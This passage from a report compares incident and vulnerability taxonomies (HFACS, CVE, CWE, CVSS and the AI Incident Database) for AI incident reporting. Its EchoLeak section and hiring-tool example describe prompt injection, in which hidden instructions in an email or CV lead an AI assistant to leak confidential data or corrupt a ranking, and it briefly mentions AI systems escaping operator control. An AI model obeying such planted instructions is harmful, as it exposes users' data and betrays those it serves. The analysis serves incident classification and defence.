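The codes solve the problem of combining national databases, which the 2003 directive had left unsolved. But there is no good evidence that the combined data made flying safer. The European Commission thinks increased reporting may have helped, but considers it impossible to be certain. On the second test, then, NASA's expert readers have had clearer successes than the pooled European codes.

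The AI Incident Database, which its founders partly modelled on aviation, collects events from many industries, so its reports do not share a setting. A confidential AI system could copy NASA's returned strip and callbacks almost unchanged. But it would need three groups of experts to spot the equivalent of a wrong holding pattern in a hospital, a bank and a car, and each group would probably want some codes of its own.

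## HFACS: a scheme for human error carried from aviation into other industries

Mining, rail, shipping and medicine have borrowed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a taxonomy of the human causes of aircraft accidents. HFACS is a better test than MedDRA of whether cause codes still work outside the sector they came from, because MedDRA spread across medical specialties and mostly leaves out causes.

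Shappell and Wiegmann wrote *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) to make accident databases more useful. Human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, but most databases could not show what kind of error occurred or what led to it. They took their structure from James Reason, who originally wrote about nuclear power plant operators. In Reason's 1990 "Swiss cheese" model, bad decisions by managers and supervisors leave holes in an organization's defences, sometimes long before anyone in the cockpit makes a mistake. The model didn't specify what the holes were. Shappell and Wiegmann identified them using more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined the categories with data from the Army, the Air Force and civil aviation.

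### Four levels of failure

| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error; decision error; perceptual error; routine violation; exceptional violation | Skipping an item on a checklist |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitation; crew resource mismanagement; personal readiness | Flying with a head cold |
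| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violation | Letting an unqualified pilot fly |
| Organizational influences | Resource management; organizational climate; operational process | Cutting the training budget |

These are the original 17 categories. Two more, for the physical and the technological environment, later brought the total to 19, according to Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*

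Some definitions require the coder to examine more than one level. A violation is a deliberate breach of the rules, and a routine violation is one that the authorities tolerate, such as always driving at 64 mph in a 55 mph zone. A coder who finds a routine violation must also look for the supervisor who tolerated it.

### Coding a crash

In January 1982 an Air Florida airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions. The first officer had said that the engine instruments did not look normal, and the captain had repeatedly dismissed this. The engines were producing too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Potomac River. A coder could work upwards from the crash:

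1. *Unsafe act.* The captain continued the takeoff despite the warnings, which is a decision error. If a rule required the captain to stop, it could also be a violation.
2. *Preconditions.* The two pilots did not work together, so the coder chooses crew resource mismanagement. The later version of HFACS also has a code for the ice, under physical environment.
3. *Supervision.* Shappell and Wiegmann suspect that a domineering captain was flying with a much less assertive first officer. If the airline paired them badly, the code is planned inappropriate operations. But the accident report did not specifically address the pairing.
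4. *Organization.* The investigation did identify other problems with training and staffing. These could come under resource management, or under inadequate supervision one level down, depending on who was responsible.

Less evidence is available at each step. An investigator who can still interview the airline's schedulers can use the category for bad crew pairings as a reminder to ask about them. Someone coding from a finished report that doesn't mention pairings can only leave the category blank or guess. According to Shappell's reply to Burnham (2017), researchers in the published studies typically used HFACS in the second way, to sort causes that investigators had already found.

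### What other industries changed

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) lists versions for railways, mining, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control, among others, and describes their structure as the original with slight variations. Some applications keep the general categories. Madigan, Golightly and Madders coded 78 reports of minor railway incidents in *Application of Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to UK rail*. *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care* describes a version for hospitals. *The evolution of the HFACS method used in analysis of marine accidents*, by Kaptan, Sarialioğlu and colleagues, reports five versions for shipping alone.

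| Field | What stayed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | All four levels | A fifth level on top for outside factors, such as government and pressure from environmental groups |
| Shipping | The basic hierarchy | Preconditions revised in all five versions; added levels for external rules at the top and operational conditions at the bottom |
| Trauma care | Most preconditions | "Communication, coordination, and planning" instead of crew resource mismanagement; "fitness for duty" instead of personal readiness |
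| US military | Four levels and 20 similar categories | 147 detailed subcategories, called nanocodes |

The categories for supervision and organization needed the least rewriting. Ships, mines and hospitals all have supervisors and budgets, but their working conditions differ much more, which probably explains why the shipping researchers kept revising the preconditions. The new top levels fix a different problem, which is that the original HFACS stops at the airline's management and so has no code for a bad regulation.

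The upper categories may also have survived because coders used them less. Hulme and colleagues reviewed 73 studies published between 1990 and July 2018, 43 of which used HFACS. Across the methods reviewed, analysts found more contributing factors near the front line than higher up. This could mean that front-line causes are more common, or that accident reports seldom cover anything else.

Norwegian offshore oil accidents are an exception. Ergai cites a study by Aas that found an organizational factor in 74% of them, a supervisory factor in 15%, preconditions in 7% and unsafe acts in 4%. These percentages add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all factors rather than of accidents. Either way, the contrast with aviation is large enough to suggest that investigators' habits influence the totals.

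Kaptan and colleagues cite another review by Hulme's group, in which more than 60% of the HFACS studies had modified the scheme. Two industries that both report "HFACS results" may therefore need to match up the categories in their versions before anyone can compare the results. The US military has tried to avoid this problem by giving all its occupational communities a single official version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022).

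### Whether coders agree

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when researchers stayed close to the original framework. Two of the three reviewers created HFACS, but other evidence partly supports their finding. Ergai cites Li and Harris, who had two people code 523 Taiwanese air force accidents and obtained kappas from 0.44 to 0.83, depending on the category.

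The lowest figures come from air traffic control. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), whose results Ergai reports, gave two incident reports to 11 Australian military controllers. A follow-up study, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), compared controllers with human factors specialists. The highest figures in the next table come from Ergai's own experiment with 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day HFACS course. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) later published the experiment in an article also called *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*.

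| Coders | Material | Same level | Same category | Same subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 controllers | 2 whole reports | – | 39.9% | 19.8% |
| 4 controllers | Causes already picked out of 14 reports | 64.8% | 36.1% | – |
| 3 human factors specialists | The same causes | 56.4% | 34.5% | – |
| 125 safety professionals | 95 ready-made causes | 84.8% | 68.7% | – |

Agreement among the 125 professionals, corrected for chance, was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. When 59 of them repeated the task two weeks later, they chose the same category as before about 78% of the time. Four of the Australian controllers recoded reports after 4 to 20 months and matched their own earlier categories only 36% to 46% of the time.

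One explanation is that the 11 controllers had to find the causes in a report before coding them, while Ergai's coders received each cause as a short statement. But the coders in Olsen's second study were also given the causes, and their agreement was no better. Training is a likelier explanation for that result, since those coders had taught themselves from a workbook. Expertise in human factors did not seem to help, although three specialists are too few to be sure.

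Even trained coders can find real reports difficult, however. *An attribute agreement analysis method* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018) reports that agreement between coders was 72.4% in the final training round, but only 53.3% on a random sample of accident summaries. Ergai's 95 causes also included exactly five for each category, whereas a real set of accidents would have many causes of some kinds and hardly any of others.

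Even Ergai's short statements sometimes divided the coders. One described a technical worker who lacked the skills to do the job competently. Half the coders (50.4%) chose physical or mental limitation, 16% chose resource management and 15.2% chose inadequate supervision. These codes are on three different levels and suggest different remedies, perhaps moving the worker, changing how the company hires, or improving the training. All three codes could be right, because the coders may have stopped at different points in the same chain of causes.

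Coders also had trouble distinguishing categories within a level. Decision error had the lowest kappa of any category, at 0.46, and many coders confused it with skill-based error. Physical environment and failure to correct a known problem had the highest, at 0.82. Agreement on the organizational level was 0.80, so the upper categories are not always harder to apply, at least when the statement already contains the relevant facts.

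### Agreement on what did not happen

The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement, especially about the military's nanocodes. Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that Cohen and colleagues had classed three studies as showing that the military version was reliable, although the researchers who ran those studies had not accepted its reliability for the causes of the accidents. Coders in those studies agreed mainly on which nanocodes did not apply.

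Suppose two coders each mark five of the 147 nanocodes, with none in common. They disagree on ten codes and agree on the other 137, or 93%, because both left those blank. Ordinary kappa is slightly below zero, which is appropriate for two people who found entirely different causes. But some researchers use free-marginal kappa, which assumes coders would agree on half of all yes-or-no choices by chance. The result is then (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.86.

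Ergai lists this version as the measure used in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), where 22 military officers averaged about 0.75. Much of that agreement could come from codes that nobody would have chosen. In an earlier study of the military version, 123 students reached only 24% to 43% agreement at the nanocode level.

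Shappell replied that "nanocodes are not HFACS" and that the military should have reduced the number of nanocodes instead of giving up the framework. By then the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground accident because the coding was unreliable. Shappell is right that poor agreement on nanocodes does not discredit the 19 categories. But a safety manager can do little with "decision error" and needs a code as specific as the suggested nanocode "pilot misdiagnosed engine failure" to know what to fix.

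Agreement between HFACS coders seems to depend on their training, the quality of the reports and the number of codes, rather than on the sector. Ergai's causes came from fields as different as mining and hotels. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, three trained analysts coded observations from heart operations with kappas of 0.635 and 0.642. Olsen's controllers and specialists, who agreed least on categories, all coded aviation reports. A fairer comparison would need equally trained coders and equally detailed reports from two sectors.

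### Fixed categories and open maps

The safety researcher Paul Salmon, a co-author of the 2019 review, and colleagues have criticised HFACS on different grounds. They argue that fixed categories limit what analysts find, and they prefer AcciMap, in which analysts draw the decisions and events behind an accident and connect them with arrows. The map has six levels, from government policy down to equipment and surroundings, but no list of failure types. An AcciMap of the Air Florida crash could include a regulator's decision and show how it affected the airline. HFACS would need a new level to include the decision, and even then its codes would not show the connection.

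The mining and shipping versions support this criticism, since their designers had to add causes that the original did not cover. They also show that a taxonomy can be corrected, although each correction makes new records harder to compare with older ones.

People usually defend fixed categories by arguing that nobody can count causes across maps if every analyst describes them differently. Kaptan and colleagues report that Salmon and colleagues later combined 23 AcciMap studies, but first had to sort 5,587 causes into 79 types. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) suggests that the lack of such a scheme may limit practitioners' use of the method. Its own scheme, for organised outdoor activities, has 14 codes and 107 more specific descriptors. Analysts can therefore pool maps made without fixed categories, but only with a taxonomy. Sorting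 the causes afterwards still has the advantage that analysts can re-sort them when they discover a new type.

Fixed codes have produced some results that would be hard to get from separate maps. Ergai describes a study in which Berry, Stringfellow and Shappell looked for HFACS categories that tended to occur together in seven industries, including mining and entertainment. They found 15 associated pairs, eight of them between preconditions and unsafe acts. With 19 categories, there are 131 possible pairs from different levels. If the researchers tested all of them at the usual 5% threshold without a correction, they would expect six or seven to appear by chance. Coders who know Reason's theory might also look harder for a supervisory failure once they have found a front-line one. The study is suggestive, but finding a correlation between two broad codes is far from discovering a hazard.

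### From pilots to AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same approach to AI agents, systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. It cites HFACS as a precedent and borrows the idea that investigators should trace the chain of causes back from the final error, but most of its categories are different.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
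|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data; learning methods; the developer's standing instructions; scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools | A filter misses malicious text |
| Contextual factors | The task; the tools; the available information | The user's instructions are vague |
| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; action | The agent overlooks an error message |

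The four kinds of cognitive error follow earlier work by Xing and colleagues. Ezell and colleagues use them to describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person. In their example, a coding agent has to add payments to a website. Overlooking existing code and planning a duplicate is an observation error. Failing to recognise that subscriptions require repeated billing is an error of understanding. Building its own card form when a safer one is available is a decision error, and leaving out error handling is an error of action.

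The framework has no equivalent of the two upper levels of HFACS. If a company shortened its safety testing to meet a launch date, an HFACS coder could code this as "operational process", but Ezell and colleagues list only the technical consequences, such as poor filtering. The omission is strange because they describe human factors methods as tracing causes back to organizational practices. The missing human check in the Baltimore school case would also have no obvious code.

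They try the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could identify a system factor (the scaffolding did not block the instructions or the leak) and a contextual factor (Copilot had access to the malicious email), but not the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request, or it may have distinguished the two and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to its defences to tell which, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

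Such records may not exist for long. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current agents may not record enough to trace an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system version and details of the tools. They also recommend that companies keep fuller logs for investigators.

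The only evidence so far that the framework works is one example, which its designers coded themselves from public information. They report no test of whether independent coders agree. The HFACS results suggest where problems would arise. The new framework classes "misinterpretation of information" as an error of understanding and "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions" as a decision-making error, and coders could easily confuse the two. Ezell and colleagues accept some overlap between system and contextual factors, and advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy. That is sensible for an investigation, but it would make counts by category unreliable.

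They also acknowledge that they have not covered sector-specific causes. If AI follows the pattern of HFACS, most changes for individual sectors will be to the contextual factors, which most resemble its preconditions. The system factors could probably stay the same, since a bank and a hospital may be using the same model. To check this, researchers could give matching sets of agent logs from both organizations to equally trained coders and measure agreement separately for each group of factors.

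## CVE, CWE and CVSS: names, weakness types and severity scores for software flaws

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Ezell and colleagues could only partly classify, also has a public record in three cybersecurity schemes. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each software flaw a name, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts flaws by type, and CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates their severity. Hospitals, banks and airlines can all use these schemes, largely because they run much of the same software and need the same patches.

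The schemes describe vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, rather than incidents. In Wei and Heim's terms, a vulnerability is a hazard. A flaw can have a record even if nobody ever exploits it, and a thief with a stolen password may cause a serious incident without using any recorded flaw.

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE and CWE with US government funding. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists every CVE record and has traditionally added details such as a weakness type and a score.

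### One flaw in three schemes

| Scheme | What it provides | Entry for the Copilot flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A name | CVE-2025-32711 |
| CWE | A type of weakness | CWE-74 (injection); originally CWE-77 (command injection) |
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | 9.3 from Microsoft; 7.5 from the NVD |

Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier in April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. The copy in GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, describes the flaw in one sentence as an AI command injection that could disclose information over a network. The identifier contains only a year and a serial number.

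CWE entries form a hierarchy. A "class" is abstract and usually applies to any technology, a "base" is specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent the weakness, and a "variant" is narrower still. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the flaw was first labelled CWE-77, a class for command injection. Microsoft's entry now has CWE-74, a broader class that also covers attacks on databases and web pages. In *CWE-74*, MITRE discourages using that label for real flaws. The entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), still had the old label, so a search by type could find the flaw in one database and miss it in another.

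A more specific label, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, had existed since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves a language model unable to distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions. But MITRE adds that another label may be needed if the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, and the hidden instructions in the EchoLeak email were arguably such material. So Microsoft may have had a good reason to avoid the specific label, although other developers learn much less from the broad one.

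The two scores come from the same formula. CVSS version 3.1 has eight metrics, which cover how an attacker could reach the flaw and what damage could follow. The formula turns them into two subscores, exploitability and impact:

score = exploitability + impact, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component's security scope

score = 1.08 × (exploitability + impact), if it spreads further

The result is rounded up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on an exploitability of 3.9 but disagreed about two other metrics. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot's own scope and that an attacker could alter some data, while the NVD judged that neither could happen. The next table applies the formula to all four combinations of these judgments.

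| Does the scope change? | Effect on data integrity | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 7.5 (NVD) | High |
| No | Low | 8.2 | High |
| Yes | None | 8.6 | High |
| Yes | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) | Critical |

It took both disagreements to change the rating. A company that patches critical flaws first would treat this flaw differently depending on which score it used.

### Why the name works everywhere

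People can use CVE-2025-32711 and know they mean the same flaw, even if they disagree about whether its severity score should be 9.3 or 7.5, or whether it belongs under CWE-74 or CWE-77. GCVE has its own numbering system, which puts a prefix in front of the CVE number. Mapping names between systems is trivial, but mapping causes usually takes more work.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) distinguishes a flaw in one installed copy of a product, a flaw in the product itself, and a category of flaws. CVE names mostly refer to flaws in products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a single name when several products share the same faulty code. If a hospital's scanner and a bank's server contain the same faulty library, both owners can look up one CVE name and find out about the patch, even though nobody has compared the harm the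 flaw could do to patients and to bank customers.

A CVE name requires agreement that a vulnerability exists. Organizations called numbering authorities decide this, and the product's maker usually gets the first chance. OpenAI, for example, assigns CVE names for its own products. If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses to name it or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide. If a numbering authority can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, under the rules it should lean towards assigning a name so that people can discuss the problem.

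The rules also require each record to give a type or cause, preferably a CWE label. Since August 2026, an authority that does not know the type or cause may leave it out temporarily. Regional or industry bodies within the programme may add guidance for their own members. CVE therefore has a common core with a little room for sector rules, but it doesn't need a sector-specific way of naming flaws.

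The shared name may be less useful for AI products than for ordinary software. The Copilot record identifies the product but not the language model behind it, and the version field contains only a dash. A bank that had built an assistant on the same model could not find the record by searching for the model. Leaving the model out may be appropriate here, since the fault could lie in Copilot's code around the model.

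Another rule applies to products that are vulnerable because of how they use someone else's product. If there was a secure way to use that product, the flaw in each vulnerable product gets its own name; otherwise the flaws share one name. It is debatable whether any fully secure way exists to feed outside text to a language model. When authorities are unsure, the rules favour separate names, so similar flaws in 50 AI assistants would probably have 50 names. Readers would then have to rely on the weakness types to find out that the flaws were similar.

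Even for ordinary software, inconsistent product names make it difficult to know which products a name applies to and create false alarms, a Red Hat speaker said at a July 2026 forum, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). A field for the underlying AI model would also need consistent spelling and version numbers.

### Disagreement about weakness types

Different databases often assign different weakness types to the same flaw. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found that 44.3% of the flaws labelled by both the NVD and Red Hat had different CWE labels. For one of them, the NVD chose "out-of-bounds write" and Red Hat chose a broader label for memory errors, and both could be correct. 25.4% of the NVD's records and 42.3% of Red Hat's had no label.

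A larger study, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate reasonable differences from mistakes. It used an AI tool to read the descriptions, code and patches for 15,556 flaws in open-source software. The tool chose exactly the same label as the NVD for 49.7% of them. Another 31.4% of the NVD's labels were defensible alternatives, and 3.6% contradicted the evidence.

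The first figure understates the NVD's accuracy, because the tool also makes mistakes. In a test on 100 flaws that people had labelled carefully, the tool chose the right label for 85. If it was equally accurate on the full set, and its mistakes were unrelated to the NVD's and never produced the same wrong label, the NVD's true accuracy would be about 58%. The figure for contradictions is more reliable because the researchers reviewed all 564 suspected errors themselves and confirmed 434.

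Some of these errors give an outcome instead of a cause. In one case, encryption software could pick the same random value twice when each value was supposed to be used only once, which would let an attacker work out a key. The NVD labeled the flaw "exposure of sensitive information", but the cause was the repeated value, which has its own CWE entry. A developer searching for that mistake would miss this flaw, while someone counting information leaks would include it.

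Counting at a higher level of the hierarchy would not fix most of the confirmed errors, because about 80% of them put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses, whereas most of the Norwegian coders' substitutions in MedDRA stayed within the right high level term. A few simple rules could not remove the confirmed errors either, because 94.8% of the corrections from one particular label to another occurred only once. The organization that assigned the label predicted its precision better than the year, the programming language or the severity of the flaw did. This suggests that training and habits matter a lot, as they did with HFACS.

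Counts based on these labels are still useful. MITRE uses NVD data to rank the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness, and in 2022 out-of-bounds writes ranked first and cross-site scripting second. Such a ranking can help a software company decide what to teach its programmers. But small changes in rank may come from changes in labelling, especially since the share of labels that contradict the evidence rose from roughly 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% in 2021–2026.

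### Disagreement about severity

Severity scores are also inconsistent, even when people score the same description. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from a set of eight. Most said they often rated similar flaws at work.

The worst results were for scope, one of the two metrics on which Microsoft and the NVD differed. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets you "10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". The measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was below 0.1 for all five.

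Other metrics depended on how people interpreted an ordinary phrase. One flaw let an attacker save a malicious script on a web page, and the script ran when somebody opened the page. CVSS has a metric for whether an attack requires "user interaction". In the official examples, opening the page counts as interaction, but only 58% of participants counted it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original problems, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from individuals changing their own ratings, not from disagreement between sectors or companies.

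The researchers had chosen metrics that experts found troublesome, so results for other metrics may be better. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, selected most of its flaws at random and still found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's. In the 2023 study, more years of experience with CVSS did not improve participants' answers, but consulting the official documents while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read those documents.

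Most CVSS users found the system inconsistent but still useful, partly because customers recognise the scores. A rough shared score can help a company rank thousands of flaws, but it is a poor basis for a rule that depends on the difference between 8.9 and 9.0. Version 4.0 of CVSS, which FIRST released later in 2023, dropped the scope metric.

### Scoring a flaw in a medical device

Even consistent scores would not suit every sector. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet change the prices in an online shop, and another lets someone on a hospital's local network change the dose on an infusion pump. Both attacks are easy, need no password or help from a user, and affect only the integrity of data. Under CVSS 3.1, the shop's flaw scores 7.5 (high) and the pump's scores 6.5 (medium), because the formula includes the attacker's need to be on a nearby network but not the harm to the patient.

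MITRE wrote guidance for this problem, the *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, which the FDA accepted in 2020 as a tool for manufacturers. The rubric keeps the general metrics and formula but takes the scorer through questions about how people use the device, such as whether the flaw could affect patient data, diagnosis or treatment. These questions should help two manufacturers reach the same answers, but they can't add a metric that the formula lacks, so the pump would probably still score 6.5.

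CVSS has an optional "environmental" score for local conditions. If the hospital marks data integrity as especially important, the pump's score rises to 8.3. However, only 55% of the participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues used any of the optional scores at work. Version 4.0 added an optional metric for physical safety. Medicine therefore needed sector guidance first, and the common score later covered part of what was missing.

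A similar rubric could show how to apply a general AI severity scale to incidents such as a refused loan or a wrong diagnosis. It would make the scores more useful within each sector, though a score of 8 from a bank might still not be comparable to an 8 from a hospital.

### More flaws than anyone can analyse

The number of reported flaws has grown much faster than the staff who label them. Submissions to CVE rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and the NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024. It analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not catch up.

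On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws that could have a widespread impact, and lists the rest, along with the older backlog, without scheduling analysis. Users can ask for a particular flaw to be analysed. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already provided one.

The criteria make sense for a national database, but they could give low priority to a flaw in a specialised product that is very serious for the few hospitals that use it. Now that second scores are no longer routine, Microsoft's 9.3 for the Copilot flaw might well be the only score if the flaw were published today. Databases would then show fewer disagreements, though scorers would not agree any more than before.

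In spring 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 18,247 new CVE records so far that year, a rise of 27.9%. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum said AI tools were producing many more reports, including duplicates and false alarms. They also pointed out that attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

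CVE's dependence on US government funding is another weakness. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract for running CVE would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the programme, extended the contract at the last moment. SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026) describes the fears of Katie Noble, a CVE board member, about both funding and the surge in AI-generated reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a CISA official was more optimistic in August, telling a conference that the programme "will find a way to scale". MedDRA is less exposed to one government's budget because drug companies pay fees for it.

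CVE naming has kept up better than CWE labeling and CVSS scoring, because numbering authorities in many organizations can issue names, while careful labels and scores depend on scarce experts. An AI incident reporting scheme that required a detailed cause code for every report would probably develop a similar backlog.

### Extending the schemes to AI

Machine learning was almost absent from CVE until recently. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022. It concerned an email spam filter that attackers could copy and then learn to evade. By 2025 there were enough entries for Maugeri to attempt a large-scale analysis in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025).

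CVE's rules now forbid numbering authorities from accepting or rejecting a flaw solely because it involves AI. CWE has also gained a few AI entries. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, published in April 2026, lists 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses as relevant to AI products, but only four of the 17 are specific to AI.

| Entry | Weakness |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system does not properly handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it |
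| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check the output of a generative model |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts that mix outside text with the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A generative model's settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing permission check. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software. If that remains true, AI needs a small extension to CWE rather than a separate scheme. But MITRE says it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does, and several different design mistakes can allow it.

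MITRE classifies attacks on AI systems separately in ATLAS, a public collection of attackers' tactics and techniques that includes case studies. An investigator could use ATLAS to describe how an attacker approached the system, CWE to describe the mistake that let the attacker in, and CVE to name the flaw. ATLAS is a poor fit for control incidents, in which an AI system escapes its operator's control without any attacker.

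The taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers ethics and performance as well as security, so an entry can describe a biased model. Like CVE, AVID gives each vulnerability a unique name, and it can attach several reports to one vulnerability. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that AVID focuses on problems from the development phase and had only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. That is too few to show whether AVID's categories work across sectors.

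### Whether biased behaviour is a vulnerability

CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. In a hypothetical hiring tool, a language model ranks women below equally qualified men and gives first place to any applicant who hides a certain instruction in a CV. The model's obedience to the hidden instruction fits the definition because an outsider can use it to corrupt the ranking. The bias does not seem to fit, since nobody attacks anything and no security policy is broken, even though it may harm far more applicants.

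In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chip maker NVIDIA argues against assigning CVE names to bias, memorised training data and sensitivity to misleading inputs, because these are statistical properties of models. It says a CVE name should identify a separate flaw that somebody can fix, and that a name for something that affects all models would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. It makes one possible exception, for models deliberately corrupted by poisoning the training data.

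The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a similar view from the board's AI working group, which said that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. The spam filter fits this view, because its CVE name refers to the email product. But NVIDIA also publishes its own models, and its position leaves much of the responsibility with the companies that build on them.

Two parts of NVIDIA's argument are weaker than the rest. Under CVE's rules, authorities are supposed to name vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available, so the difficulty of retraining a model is not enough reason to refuse to name a flaw. Models also differ in their biases. If tests show that one version of a hiring model marks women down and another does not, naming the flaw in the first would let employers know which version to avoid.

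The main practical argument for a wider definition is that people who find harmful behaviour need somewhere to report it, and buyers need a way to check whether a product has it. The security company Palo Alto Networks agrees in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that attacks such as data poisoning fall outside CVE, but concludes that the existing system for sharing information about flaws needs to connect with efforts to catalogue AI risks.

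Harmful output that a user provokes on purpose is harder to classify. MITRE's CWE entry on prompts lists racial slurs as a possible consequence, and its entry on unchecked output covers breaches of a content policy. CWE therefore already includes weaknesses whose only effect might be offensive text. It is unclear whether a chatbot's content policy also counts as a "security policy" under CVE. Under another CVE rule, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability, and many safety filters would fit that description.

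Calling bias a vulnerability would also cause problems in CVSS and CWE. A scorer who followed the CVSS definitions would record no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the hiring tool's bias would score 0, the same as a harmless bug. A scorer who thought this absurd could choose other values until the score looked right, as a participant in Wunder and colleagues' study admitted doing for a different problem. CWE would need new weakness types for causes such as unrepresentative training data.

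A separate list of names for harmful behaviour would avoid most of these difficulties. Employers could look up the biased version of the hiring model, and security teams that already struggle with the number of new CVE records would not have to sort through its entries. AVID could be that list, and the AI Incident Database, modelled partly on CVE, names the resulting incidents. But a list helps buyers only if developers and researchers keep adding to it, and AVID has neither CVE's network of numbering authorities nor its rule that someone must decide within days.

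## The AI Incident Database: several taxonomies on one collection

The AI Incident Database gives every incident a number, much as CVE does for software flaws, and lets outside groups classify the incidents using their own taxonomies. One incident can have codes from several taxonomies, none of which is official. Because the incidents come from all sectors, the database shows fairly directly what happens when AI incident reporting has no single taxonomy.

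### From news story to numbered incident

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the database as a way to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. It was modeled on aviation's accident records and CVE, though McGregor noted that AI has no single well-defined setting like aviation's.

Most entries start as news stories. Anyone can submit a link through a web form, and an editor decides whether the story belongs to an existing incident or needs a new incident number. Incident 3, for example, combined 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that could help editors make this decision by ranking existing incidents according to how closely their text resembles a new report.

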